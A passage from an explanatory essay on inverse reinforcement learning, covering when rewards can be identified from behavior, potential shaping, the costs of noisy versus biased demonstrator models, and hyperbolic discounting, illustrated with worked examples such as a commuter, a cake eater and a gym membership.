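If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is α times the log of its probability. The greedy account therefore fits the behavior here too, in a graded form where the more readily people do something, the more they want it.

Researchers call this freedom potential shaping. It is easiest to see when the reward can also depend on the state s′ that the action leads to:

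R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero where the process ends. Entering a state adds γΦ to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ, which is worth γΦ at the time of entering, so the two cancel. Over a whole path, only −Φ of the starting state remains, whatever the person does afterward. The values of all actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount, and the differences between them don't change.

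For example, a commuter can take a bus to a café or walk straight to the office. At the café, the commuter can leave for the office or stay another hour. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | R₁ | Shaping | R₂ | Value under R₁ | Value under R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: bus to café | 0 | +9 | 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Home: walk to office | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Café: leave for office | 3 | −10 | −7 | 3 | −7 |
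| Café: stay an hour | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2.7 | −7.3 |

Under both reward functions, the bus beats the walk by 0.7 and leaving the café beats staying by 0.3, so with β = 1 the commuter takes the bus 67% of the time and leaves the café at the first opportunity 57% of the time. But under R₁ the commuter is indifferent to the café and enjoys the trip from there to the office, while under R₂ the commuter loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes the ambiguity more simply: someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

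Skalse and colleagues proved that only one other change to the reward leaves behavior the same for both noisy demonstrators, the action-by-action one and the one with an entropy bonus. The change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If the bus has a free seat half the time, a commuter who gets 4 from sitting and 0 from standing behaves exactly like one who gets 0 from sitting and 4 from standing.

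This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves, for the entropy-bonus model, that every reward function that fits the behavior gives the same difference in value between any two policies. An assistant that plans this commuter's mornings will therefore give the same advice whether it uses R₁ or R₂.

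### What goes wrong in a new environment

Suppose the bus company reroutes the bus straight to the office. If the 9 in R₂ is a reward for reaching the café, it disappears along with the stop, and both reward functions favor the walk. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. But many methods define rewards only by state and action. The 9 is then a reward for boarding the bus, so R₂ favors a ride worth 9 over a walk worth 2, while R₁ still favors the walk.

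Recording where each action leads avoids that error but introduces the other ambiguity. If the commuter gets x from sitting and 4 − x from standing, a ride on the old bus, where a seat is free half the time, is worth 2 on average for any x. On a new bus where a seat is free 90% of the time, a ride is worth 0.8x + 0.4, which could be any number. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, when the odds of an action's outcomes change, any average reward for that action under the new odds is consistent with some reward function that fits the old behavior. Skalse and Abate find that this ambiguity is harmless in the original environment for all three standard models (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-bonus), but that none of them guarantees a safe transfer to a new environment.

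An observer who has to act in the new environment must choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into those that pick any fitting reward, those that guard against the worst one, and those that average. They show that the usual prior for averaging, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies likelier than others before any behavior has been observed. They replace it with priors that treat policies evenly, and plan with the resulting average reward. This is a reasonable way to act without knowing the true reward, but it doesn't help identify that reward. On the bus, an even average over x centered on 2 would value sitting and standing equally, which is a poor guess for a commuter with a bad back.

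### Watching the same person under different conditions

The observer can work out both r and w if they can also watch the same student in another course. Suppose that waiting a week there still leaves a 60% chance of making the deadline, and that the student waits about 15% of the time. Starting now then beats waiting by 0.27r − w, which must equal 1.7 to produce that rate. Together with 0.54r − w = 4.4, this gives r = 10 and w = 1.

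The gap between the chances for starting now and for waiting has to differ enough between the two courses. If the second course's chances were 70% for starting now and 10% for waiting, the gap would again be 60 percentage points, and the student's choices would give the first equation again. If waiting left a 33% chance instead of 30%, the two equations would differ, but so slightly that an error of 0.1 in one log ratio would move the estimate of r by 3.7.

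Cao and colleagues prove the general version for demonstrators with an entropy bonus. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities, discount factors or both differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong one, which then fits both sets of behavior. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and separately treats the case where two experts differ only in their discount factors.

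The commuter example shows why a second discount factor helps. With γ = 0.5, walking to the office is optimal under R₁ (2 against 1.5). Under R₂, taking the bus to the café and never leaving is optimal, because the penalty for staying forever totals only 2, while the penalty for leaving is 7.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted rewards to a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the behavior almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a policy for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

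A real pair of this kind is harder to find. The observer needs two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience, or one person whose patience changes while nothing else does. The observer also has to know both discount factors. The ambiguity is different for people who discount hyperbolically, because the cancellation in potential shaping depends on a constant discount factor γ.

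A deadline is a more practical source of variety. If the person's reward stays the same while time runs out, early and late choices act like choices made in different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows what the final outcome is worth and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

An optimal agent's ordinary behavior doesn't show how strongly it prefers one state to another, but an observer who can design the environments can measure this with lotteries. Amin and Singh first pair up the states and let the agent choose whether to stay or switch within each pair. A knockout tournament of such choices finds the best state, and a similar one finds the worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and worst, and adjusts the odds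 until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states, about 21 experiments locate every reward to within 1% of the range. Only the unit and the zero point remain undetermined, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in dollars or cents.

Nobody can rearrange a person's life this freely, so Amin and Singh also studied an observer who can only move the walls of a maze. In one of their examples, an agent always heads for square x, so its behavior doesn't show whether it also values square y. The observer then builds a maze where x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. With γ = 0.8, this means y is worth at least a fifth as much as x. The observer needed more than one maze in their simulations. The largest reward was 10, and the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 on some square.

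### Settling the rest by assumption

Economists encountered the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice, where John Rust showed by 1994 that choices alone do not determine payoffs. Kang presents the classic remedy, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analyzed in 2002. The observer assumes that the reward for one action, often inaction, is known in every state. If the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks are also given, the choices determine all the other rewards.

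At the café, for instance, the observer might assume that an extra hour is worth 0. If leaving is worth L, staying is then worth 0.9L, and the observed difference of 0.3 gives L = 3, as in R₁. But if the hour is worth −1, staying is worth −1 + 0.9L, and the same difference gives L = −7, as in R₂. An error of 1 in the assumed value of the hour produces an error of 10 in L because the commuter could repeat the hour indefinitely.

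*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other normalizations, such as fixing the average reward in each state. In medicine, the observer could set that average from records of how patients fared under standard care. This is better than setting it by convention because it uses evidence about outcomes. The paper also points out that the choice of normalization affects predictions only when the dynamics or the discount factor change, which is when people most want the true reward.

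Another common restriction is that rewards depend only on the state, not the action. Behavior can sometimes refute this assumption, because many policies fit no state-only reward. If the assumption holds and each action has only one possible result in each state, Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the person can reach either one from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition fails when the person's states alternate strictly between days and nights. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every day and subtracting 10 from that of every night changes no decision, since the person's choices never affect whether a day or a night comes next.

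For rewards that change over time, Shehab and colleagues instead use simplicity, choosing the reward that fits the behavior with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backward from the end, extending each stretch of constant reward as far as the behavior allows, and it provably finds the minimum number of changes. Occam's razor is better justified here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the demonstrator model is fixed and the observer can't simplify the reward by complicating the planner. The method still assumes that the person's wants change rarely.

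The most common restriction makes the reward a weighted sum of known features, like the taxi driver's miles and left turns. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the identifiability results from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones. They also prove that, for rewards of this form, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the error. Their measure of error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the fit to behavior, which excludes any combination that leaves behavior unchanged. The error can therefore shrink to zero while the observer knows nothing about those excluded combinations.

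## Choosing between a noisy and a biased demonstrator model

The identifiability results assume that the observer already has the right demonstrator model. In practice, observers have to choose one, and most choose noisy rationality with a single β. This works well if a person's mistakes are scattered, but not if they mostly go in the same direction.

Suppose someone prefers fruit to cake by 1 unit but takes the cake 9 times in 10 because the cafeteria puts it at the front of the counter. Under the noisy model with β = 1, the difference in value equals the log-odds of the choice, so the observer infers that this person values cake ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than fruit. If the bias were stronger and the person took cake 99 times in 100, the observer would infer a larger preference for cake of ln 99, or about 4.6 units.

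As with the student who waits every term, more data makes the wrong answer more certain. The estimate of 2.2 has a standard error of about 1 after 10 desserts and about 0.1 after 1,000, although the true figure is −1. Nine cakes in ten desserts favor "cake is better by 2.2" over "fruit is better by 1" by about 7,000 to one, and eighteen in twenty favor it by about 50 million to one.

Changing β only rescales the answer, to 4.4 with β = 0.5 or 1.1 with β = 2. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a wrong β is harmless when the person is noisily rational, but that result doesn't apply here because this person is not noisily rational.

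A biased model can add a bias b toward whatever is at the front, like the default in Xing's model of inattentive raters. With β = 1 and b = 3.2, the observer recovers the true difference of −1, since −1 + 3.2 = 2.2. But b = 0 and a difference of 2.2 fit the same choices equally well. Switching from the noisy model to the biased one therefore leaves the observer with a range of possible answers instead of one precise wrong answer, unless other evidence shows how large b is.

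### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured both how much the wrong model costs and how much a known bias is worth. They first needed a common way to write biases down, and started from the Bellman update, the standard way to compute the value V(s) of being in state s:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ]

An optimal planner repeats this update until the values stop changing and then takes the best action in each state. Chan and colleagues produced eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part of the update at a time.

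| Part changed | Kind of error | What the planner does instead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Averages over actions, with weights proportional to exp(β × value) | β = 0 gives random choices |
| P | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales | With n = 2, an 80% chance becomes 94% |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales | With ω = 1, an even chance of 2 or 0 becomes an 88% chance of 2 |
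| R | Prospect bias | Counts a gain r as log(1 + r) and a loss of that size as −c log(1 + r) | With c = 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 as −4.8 |
| The sum | Extremal | Takes the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV(s′) | Near α = 1, only the best moment counts |
| γ | Myopic discounting | Uses a γ that is too small | With γ = 0, only the next reward counts |
| γ | Myopic planning | Applies the update only h times | With h = 5, nothing beyond five steps counts |
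| γ | Hyperbolic discounting | Replaces R + γV(s′) with (R + V(s′))/(1 + kV(s′)) | A larger k favors rewards now |

This classification covers many of the biases psychologists have described, and each row has a number that sets the strength of the bias. It leaves out errors that depend on something that isn't in the equation, such as the position of the cake on the counter, which doesn't change the odds, the rewards or the discounting.

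### What the wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues tested these planners in simulation. Experimenters can't choose which bias a volunteer has, and they have no independent record of a volunteer's preferences to check inferences against.

Most of the tests used 20 small random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states each had a reward that could take four values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each of the 64. The error measure was log loss, the negative natural log of the probability the observer gave the true reward function. An observer who gives all 64 the same probability has a loss of ln 64, about 4.2, and one who is certain of the right answer has a loss of 0.

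Chan and colleagues then compared an observer who knew each demonstrator's bias with one who treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The observer's model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had. The observer using the noisy model did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. This can happen because log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. If misleading evidence lowers the probability of the true reward function from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, the loss rises from 4.2 to 6.9.

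One of their examples uses a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is more than four steps away. A noisily rational demonstrator would take that path only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. An observer who assumes noisy rationality therefore infers that it is, whatever the top reward is actually worth.

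The comparison is somewhat unfair to the noisy model because the observer kept β at 10. A lower β would have made the observer more cautious and kept the loss closer to that of the prior. But it would not have made the evidence favor the correct preferences, for the same reason that no β corrects the inference about cake.

In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias did better than one that assumed noise, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. Confusing two kinds of myopia, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor, also did less harm than assuming noise. This is encouraging, because nobody will know a real person's exact planning horizon. But in all of these tests the demonstrator had exactly one bias, and the observer assumed roughly the right one.

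### When a bias reveals more than optimality

Chan and colleagues expected optimal demonstrators to be the most informative when the observer has the right model. Instead, every kind of error except prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than optimal behavior did, given enough data. With 30 steps, the best were optimism with ω = 3.16, illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. (The second of these is really the reverse of an illusion of control, since n = 0.1 turns an 80% chance into 53%.)

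Choices reveal a reward only if the person would have chosen differently under another reward. Suppose an observer knows that fruit brings a later health benefit worth 6, but doesn't know whether the immediate pleasure of cake is worth 2 or 4. A far-sighted person takes the fruit in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about the cake's value. A myopic person who gives the later benefit half its weight counts it as 3. This person takes the fruit if the cake is worth 2 and the cake if it is worth 4, so a single choice reveals the cake's value to an observer who knows about the halving.

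The knowledge is useful if the fruit runs out and someone has to choose between cake and a yogurt worth 3. But an observer who assumes the same person is far-sighted sees them choose the cake and concludes that it is worth more than 6.

A stronger bias can remove the advantage. Someone who gives the later benefit a sixth of its weight counts it as 1 and takes the cake in both cases, so the observer learns as little as from optimal behavior. Chan and colleagues likewise found that many bias settings, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse. For their statistical comparison, they picked the best setting of each bias after seeing the results, so they found only that a known bias can help, not that people's actual biases do.

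They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The observer considered four possible weights on keeping up speed, so its loss before it watched the driver was ln 4 = 1.386. With a planning horizon of 7 steps, the driver always merged between the two cars, and the loss barely fell, to 1.383. With horizons of 5 and 3 steps, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the loss fell to 0.824 and 0.690.

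These numbers match a simple count. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, the behavior always leaves two candidate weights, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If one weight leads to different behavior from the other three, the average loss is 0.824.

A second method, which estimates a single best reward function, gave a similar pattern. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights (1 for a perfect match) was 0.999 at horizon 3 and 0.350 at horizon 7. But Chan and colleagues started the method's search from the true weights, which a real observer would not know.

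They also proved an extreme version of the last section's point about known noise. With just one state and two actions, Boltzmann-rational behavior can reveal the reward completely where optimal behavior reveals nothing. But this requires knowing exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action, whereas the myopic dessert eater reveals the answer in one choice.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to demonstrate myopically on purpose. This might work for teaching a robot, where the demonstrator and the observer can agree on the bias beforehand. It doesn't help an observer of ordinary life, who has to find out what the bias is.

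### Tests on human behavior

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may demonstrate a task badly and still be a good judge of how others do it. A doctor may check an AI system's answer more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would. People's energy and motivation also change during a session. A noisy model with a single β can't represent these differences. The paper is a position paper without experiments, so it gives reasons to doubt the noisy model but doesn't measure how badly that model performs.

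*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tests the noisy model on recorded human play. Its first example is a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the noisy model gives route A a probability of 10% each day, the probability of four such days is 1 in 10,000, and the model still gives route A 10% on the fifth day. The model misses people's tendency to repeat their errors because, once the reward is known, earlier choices don't affect its predictions.

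Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

In this model, good policies are more likely, but each person has one policy and keeps it. After someone takes route A for four days, most of the probability is on policies that favor route A, so the model predicts route A on the fifth day too. The observer doesn't have to revise the reward to explain the repetition.

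Laidlaw and Dragan compared the two models on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The data came from pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts, with each game lasting about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. At each step, the models predicted a player's next action from everything that player had done so far. The noisy model was no more accurate than random guessing in any layout. The policy model predicted almost as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games, even though it had seen no human play before the game began.

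Part of this gap comes from pauses. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. This is why a version of the policy model with no information about the reward at first looked about as good as the full one. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the pauses, the noisy model predicted better than before, though still worse than the policy and imitation models. They had also set β = 10 without fitting it to the players. Since β = 0 is random guessing, a fitted β could have done at least as well as random guessing on the data used to fit it. The experiment is good evidence that errors persist over time, but it makes the noisy model look less useful than it is.

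It also doesn't test value learning, because the models were given the players' goal of delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about rewards, but left this for later work.

For the cake eater, the policy model would keep the observer from becoming certain of the wrong answer, but the observer would still be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose, as a simplification, that the person chooses a dessert habit once, by the noisy rule with β = 1, and then keeps it. Someone who prefers fruit by 1 settles on cake 27% of the time, and someone who prefers cake by 1 does so 73% of the time. A cake habit therefore favors the wrong answer by 2.7 to 1, however many desserts the observer records.

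More recent comparisons had similar results. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studied people building houses in Minecraft. Models that chose near-optimal actions for a known goal predicted people's actions poorly and built faster than people did. Models that imitated human play, with or without planning, predicted people's actions well. An imitation model with memory of earlier moves did better than one given only the current state, which again suggests that a person's past behavior contains information that the noisy model discards.

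An observer who rules out simple noise must still work out which bias, if any, explains the behavior. *Bias or Optimality* (2025) examined people who repeatedly chose between two options with unknown chances of paying out. These people switched options less often than an unbiased learner with a constant learning rate would. A model with confirmation bias, which learns more from results that support its earlier choices, fitted their behavior well. So did a Bayesian learner with no such bias, whose beliefs change less as evidence accumulates. An observer who compared these people only with the constant-rate learner would have corrected for a bias they may not have.

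### When one noise parameter is enough

A single β is often enough to predict behavior under unchanged conditions. A caterer deciding how many slices of cake to order can use the 90% figure without knowing the reason for it.

A single noise parameter can sometimes carry over to a related situation. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) fitted noise levels to people playing the Dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. The spread of these levels across players predicted offers well in the Ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse and leave both with nothing. Predicting Dictator game offers from noise levels fitted to the Ultimatum game also worked.

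Good predictions don't guarantee a good account of what people want, though. A model that assumes players care only about their own money has to treat every gift in the Dictator game as an error. With fitted noise, it may predict the next gift well, but an assistant using it to help the players would advise them to keep everything.

For learning values, a single β is a reasonable choice when the observer can find no pattern in the mistakes. Several kinds of pattern are easy to look for, including dependence on the result of the previous round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people playing rock-paper-scissors tended to repeat a move after a win and change it after a loss. Such a player may still use each move a third of the time, so a noisy model of overall frequencies fits perfectly. The observer can see the pattern only by comparing moves after wins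 with moves after losses.

A demonstrator's choices can also reverse as the problem gets harder. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star when the route is easy to find, but to a blue star when reaching the orange one takes a harder search. No reward for the two stars makes all of its paths optimal, but a limit on how far ahead it can look explains them.

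Time to think can have a similar effect. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), an economics paper, models choices using a constant utility and bias, and a noise level that changes with deliberation time. Suppose we divide only the utility difference by the noise level, leaving the lean unchanged. When the cake eater chooses quickly, with a noise level of 1, the log-odds of taking cake are −1 + 3.2 = 2.2. If thinking longer reduces the noise level to 0.25, the log-odds become −4 + 3.2 = −0.8, and the person takes cake only 31% of the time. If noise falls with deliberation and the lean doesn't change, the direction in which choices move shows which dessert the person prefers.

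An observer can also simulate new behavior from the fitted noisy model and compare it with the original. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, did this with a simulated driver who tends to ignore ice, which makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They gave ordinary IRL the true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting obstacles. They then used 100 trips to fit two kinds of randomness, an extra reward for driving on ice, and the discount factor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second, behaved more erratically, and sometimes never reached the goal.

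These signs show that independent noise is the wrong description of the person's behavior, but none of them proves that the person is making a mistake. Someone who takes fruit on the day after cake may like variety.

### What a richer model costs

Richer models take more computation and often more data. In a simulator built on real traffic scenes, Banerjee and colleagues needed at least 80 trips, or 12 minutes of driving, to estimate how strongly three attention biases affected each simulated driver, with the reward already known. In a simpler simulation, they could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers mostly attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behavior gives less evidence of this more dangerous bias. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies to train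 their predictor and found that the procedure for computing the policy distribution was prone to instability. When Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn the bias, the learned planner's errors offset most of the benefit.

An easier compromise is to keep the noisy model but lower β for choices that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tested this on language models, using simulated ratings that favored the biased answer three times out of four. Whether β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the trained model gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. When a second language model judged which ratings looked biased and β fell toward zero for those, the trained model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time.

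The method works by giving most of the weight to the quarter of the ratings that were right. For the cake eater, this would mean ignoring most of the cake days and trusting the fruit days, which requires a judge who already suspects that cake is the mistake. The gains therefore depended on how often the judge was right. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

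A richer model can also fit the behavior better while revealing less about what the person wants. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compared rational choice with several models of limited rationality, using data from people who had chosen from every possible menu of a set of options. One model assumes that people first make a shortlist by one criterion and then choose from it by another. Its most structured version fitted 93 of 167 people in one sample almost perfectly. But for nearly everyone whose behavior rational choice could approximately explain, that approximate fit narrowed down their preferences more than the perfect fit of any richer model did. The extra criterion in a shortlisting model can account for a choice that would otherwise have been evidence about preferences. The cake example shows that a narrower answer isn't necessarily more accurate, but the simpler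 model may be the better choice when errors are few and scattered.

Comparing several people helps separate personal biases from shared wants. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) assume that all demonstrators share one true reward, and that each has a personal distortion of it and a personal β. Their method estimates all of these together, giving more precise demonstrators more influence on the shared reward. But the best-fitting shared reward isn't unique, because adding a term to it and subtracting the same term from everyone's distortion leaves the predicted behavior unchanged.

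If everyone in the cafeteria is biased toward the front of the counter by the same amount, comparing customers won't reveal the bias, but moving the cake to the back could. If the bias caused the cake choices and the new position removes it, the customer who prefers fruit by 1 will take cake 27% of the time, whereas the noisy model still predicts 90%.

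## Inferring values from people who are short-sighted or change their plans

The cafeteria customer's bias depends on where the cake is, but other biases depend on when a reward arrives. These can make a person abandon a plan without having learned anything new. For example, someone buys a gym membership in January, intending to use it, then goes home every evening instead. An observer could infer from the purchase that this person wants to exercise, or from the missed workouts that they don't.

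### Why exponential discounting keeps plans stable

A discount function d(t) gives the weight that a person puts on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Exponential discounting uses d(t) = γᵗ and hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where γ and k are constants. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call a discount function temporally consistent if postponing two streams of rewards by the same amount never changes which one the person prefers. Exponential discounting is temporally consistent because postponing by n steps multiplies the value of each stream by γⁿ.

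Exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ, is the only kind that never leads a person to change plans merely because time has passed, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. Suppose someone can have a reward of 1 after t steps or a reward of x one step later. They wait if x is greater than d(t)/d(t+1). If that ratio varies with t, some x lies between two of its values, and the person will wait for this x at one distance but not at another. To prevent this, the ratio must be constant, which means d(t) = γᵗ.

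With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The ratio of each weight to the next is 2 for a one-step delay starting now, 1.5 for one starting a step from now and about 1.03 for one starting 30 steps from now. Someone offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 can therefore plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1. At the gym, the person can exercise, for a reward of −16 followed by 30 one step later, or go home, for a reward of 0. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

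At the start, buying a membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership and is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The preference reverses only because moving one step closer to the workout and its benefit doubles the weight of the effort but raises the weight of the benefit by just half.

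What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three types.

| Type | How the person chooses | What happens | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Makes the best plan afresh at each step and expects to keep to it | Buys and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the best action, given what they will really do later | Goes home without buying | 0 |

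All three types behave identically under exponential discounting but can differ under hyperbolic discounting, so a complete demonstrator model must specify the person's type as well as that they discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate leave open which type describes people best.

Suppose an observer assumes exponential discounting and sees the naive person buy and go home. With the true rewards, an exponential discounter buys and exercises if γ is above about 0.59 and otherwise never buys, so no γ explains this behavior. The observer has to infer different rewards. If going home is worth 0 from anywhere, the only reward this person collects is the one for paying. An optimal person would buy and go home rather than go straight home only if paying were worth at least 0, so the observer concludes that the person doesn't mind paying, or likes it.

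Adding noise makes the observer's conclusion more precise but no more accurate. With β = 1, the naive person buys 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time. The noisily rational observer infers from the 27% that exercising is worth 1 less than going home. Since going home is then the best option at the gym, the observer infers from the 73% that paying itself has a reward of +1. If the observer knows that the benefit is worth 30 and assumes γ = 0.9, it estimates the effort of exercising at −28 instead of −16. An assistant that acted on these inferences would renew the membership every year and cancel the training sessions.

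An observer can make this mistake even with the right discount function. An observer who knows that d(t) = 1/(1 + t) but assumes the person is sophisticated also infers a reward of +1 for paying, since a sophisticated person would have known that they would go home.

A sophisticated person misleads the exponential observer differently. They never buy, so an observer with γ = 0.9 who knows the price and the effort concludes that the benefit is worth at most 19.

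### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

An observer who doesn't know how someone discounts future rewards can try to infer it together with what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice sets out by the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, but turns off when she gets close to a donut store, D2, and eats there. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to D1, a branch of the same store nearer her starting point. Beth takes a longer route to the Vegetarian Cafe that avoids D2.

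Each restaurant has one reward on arrival and another a step later, so that food can be tempting now and disappointing afterward. Suppose a donut is worth 10 and then −6, a meal at the cafe is worth 4 and then 8, and k = 1. The options then have these values from the starting point:

| Option | Steps away | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut store D1 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Donut store D2 | 5 | 0.81 |
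| Cafe, short route past D2 | 7 | 1.39 |
| Cafe, long route | 9 | 1.13 |

Alice is naive and takes the short route because it has the highest value. But at the door of D2, the donut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.3, so she takes the donut. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in a donut, so she chooses the long route, which is better than D1.

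Evans and colleagues described each possible person by the rewards of the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, the discount parameter k, the amount of noise, and a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). A program then applied Bayes' rule to every combination on a grid, starting with all values within fixed ranges equally likely.

From Alice's walk, the program inferred that she was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the cafe more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. Beth's detour suggested that the cafe was not worth a great deal to her relative to k, since otherwise she could have walked past D2 without giving in.

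Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to get there. The program assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the cafe, and a higher probability when its prior favored less noise. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

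The researchers had no real diners whose preferences they could check, so they compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety.

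In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. They were not shown the earlier trips or told what the walker knew, and they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the walks only for a narrow range of rewards. So people readily infer temptation, but mostly when they already have reason to think the person wanted something else.

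For the set of three walks, 54% of 50 judges thought that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the program's 59%, but it is weak evidence. Even their stated margin of error, 7 percentage points, includes a 50–50 split. The two figures also measure different things. If every judge had thought the cafe 59% likely and named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the cafe. The result shows that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they want most. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgment.

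### What stays ambiguous when the discounting is known

Suppose the observer knows the gym-goer's exact demonstrator model, which is naive with k = 1 and β = 1. Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of naive and sophisticated people then determines the reward function up to an adapted form of potential shaping. The usual shaping formula doesn't apply without a constant γ, so the observer has to work backward from the end of the task to find the rewards that fit. These rewards depend on the transition probabilities.

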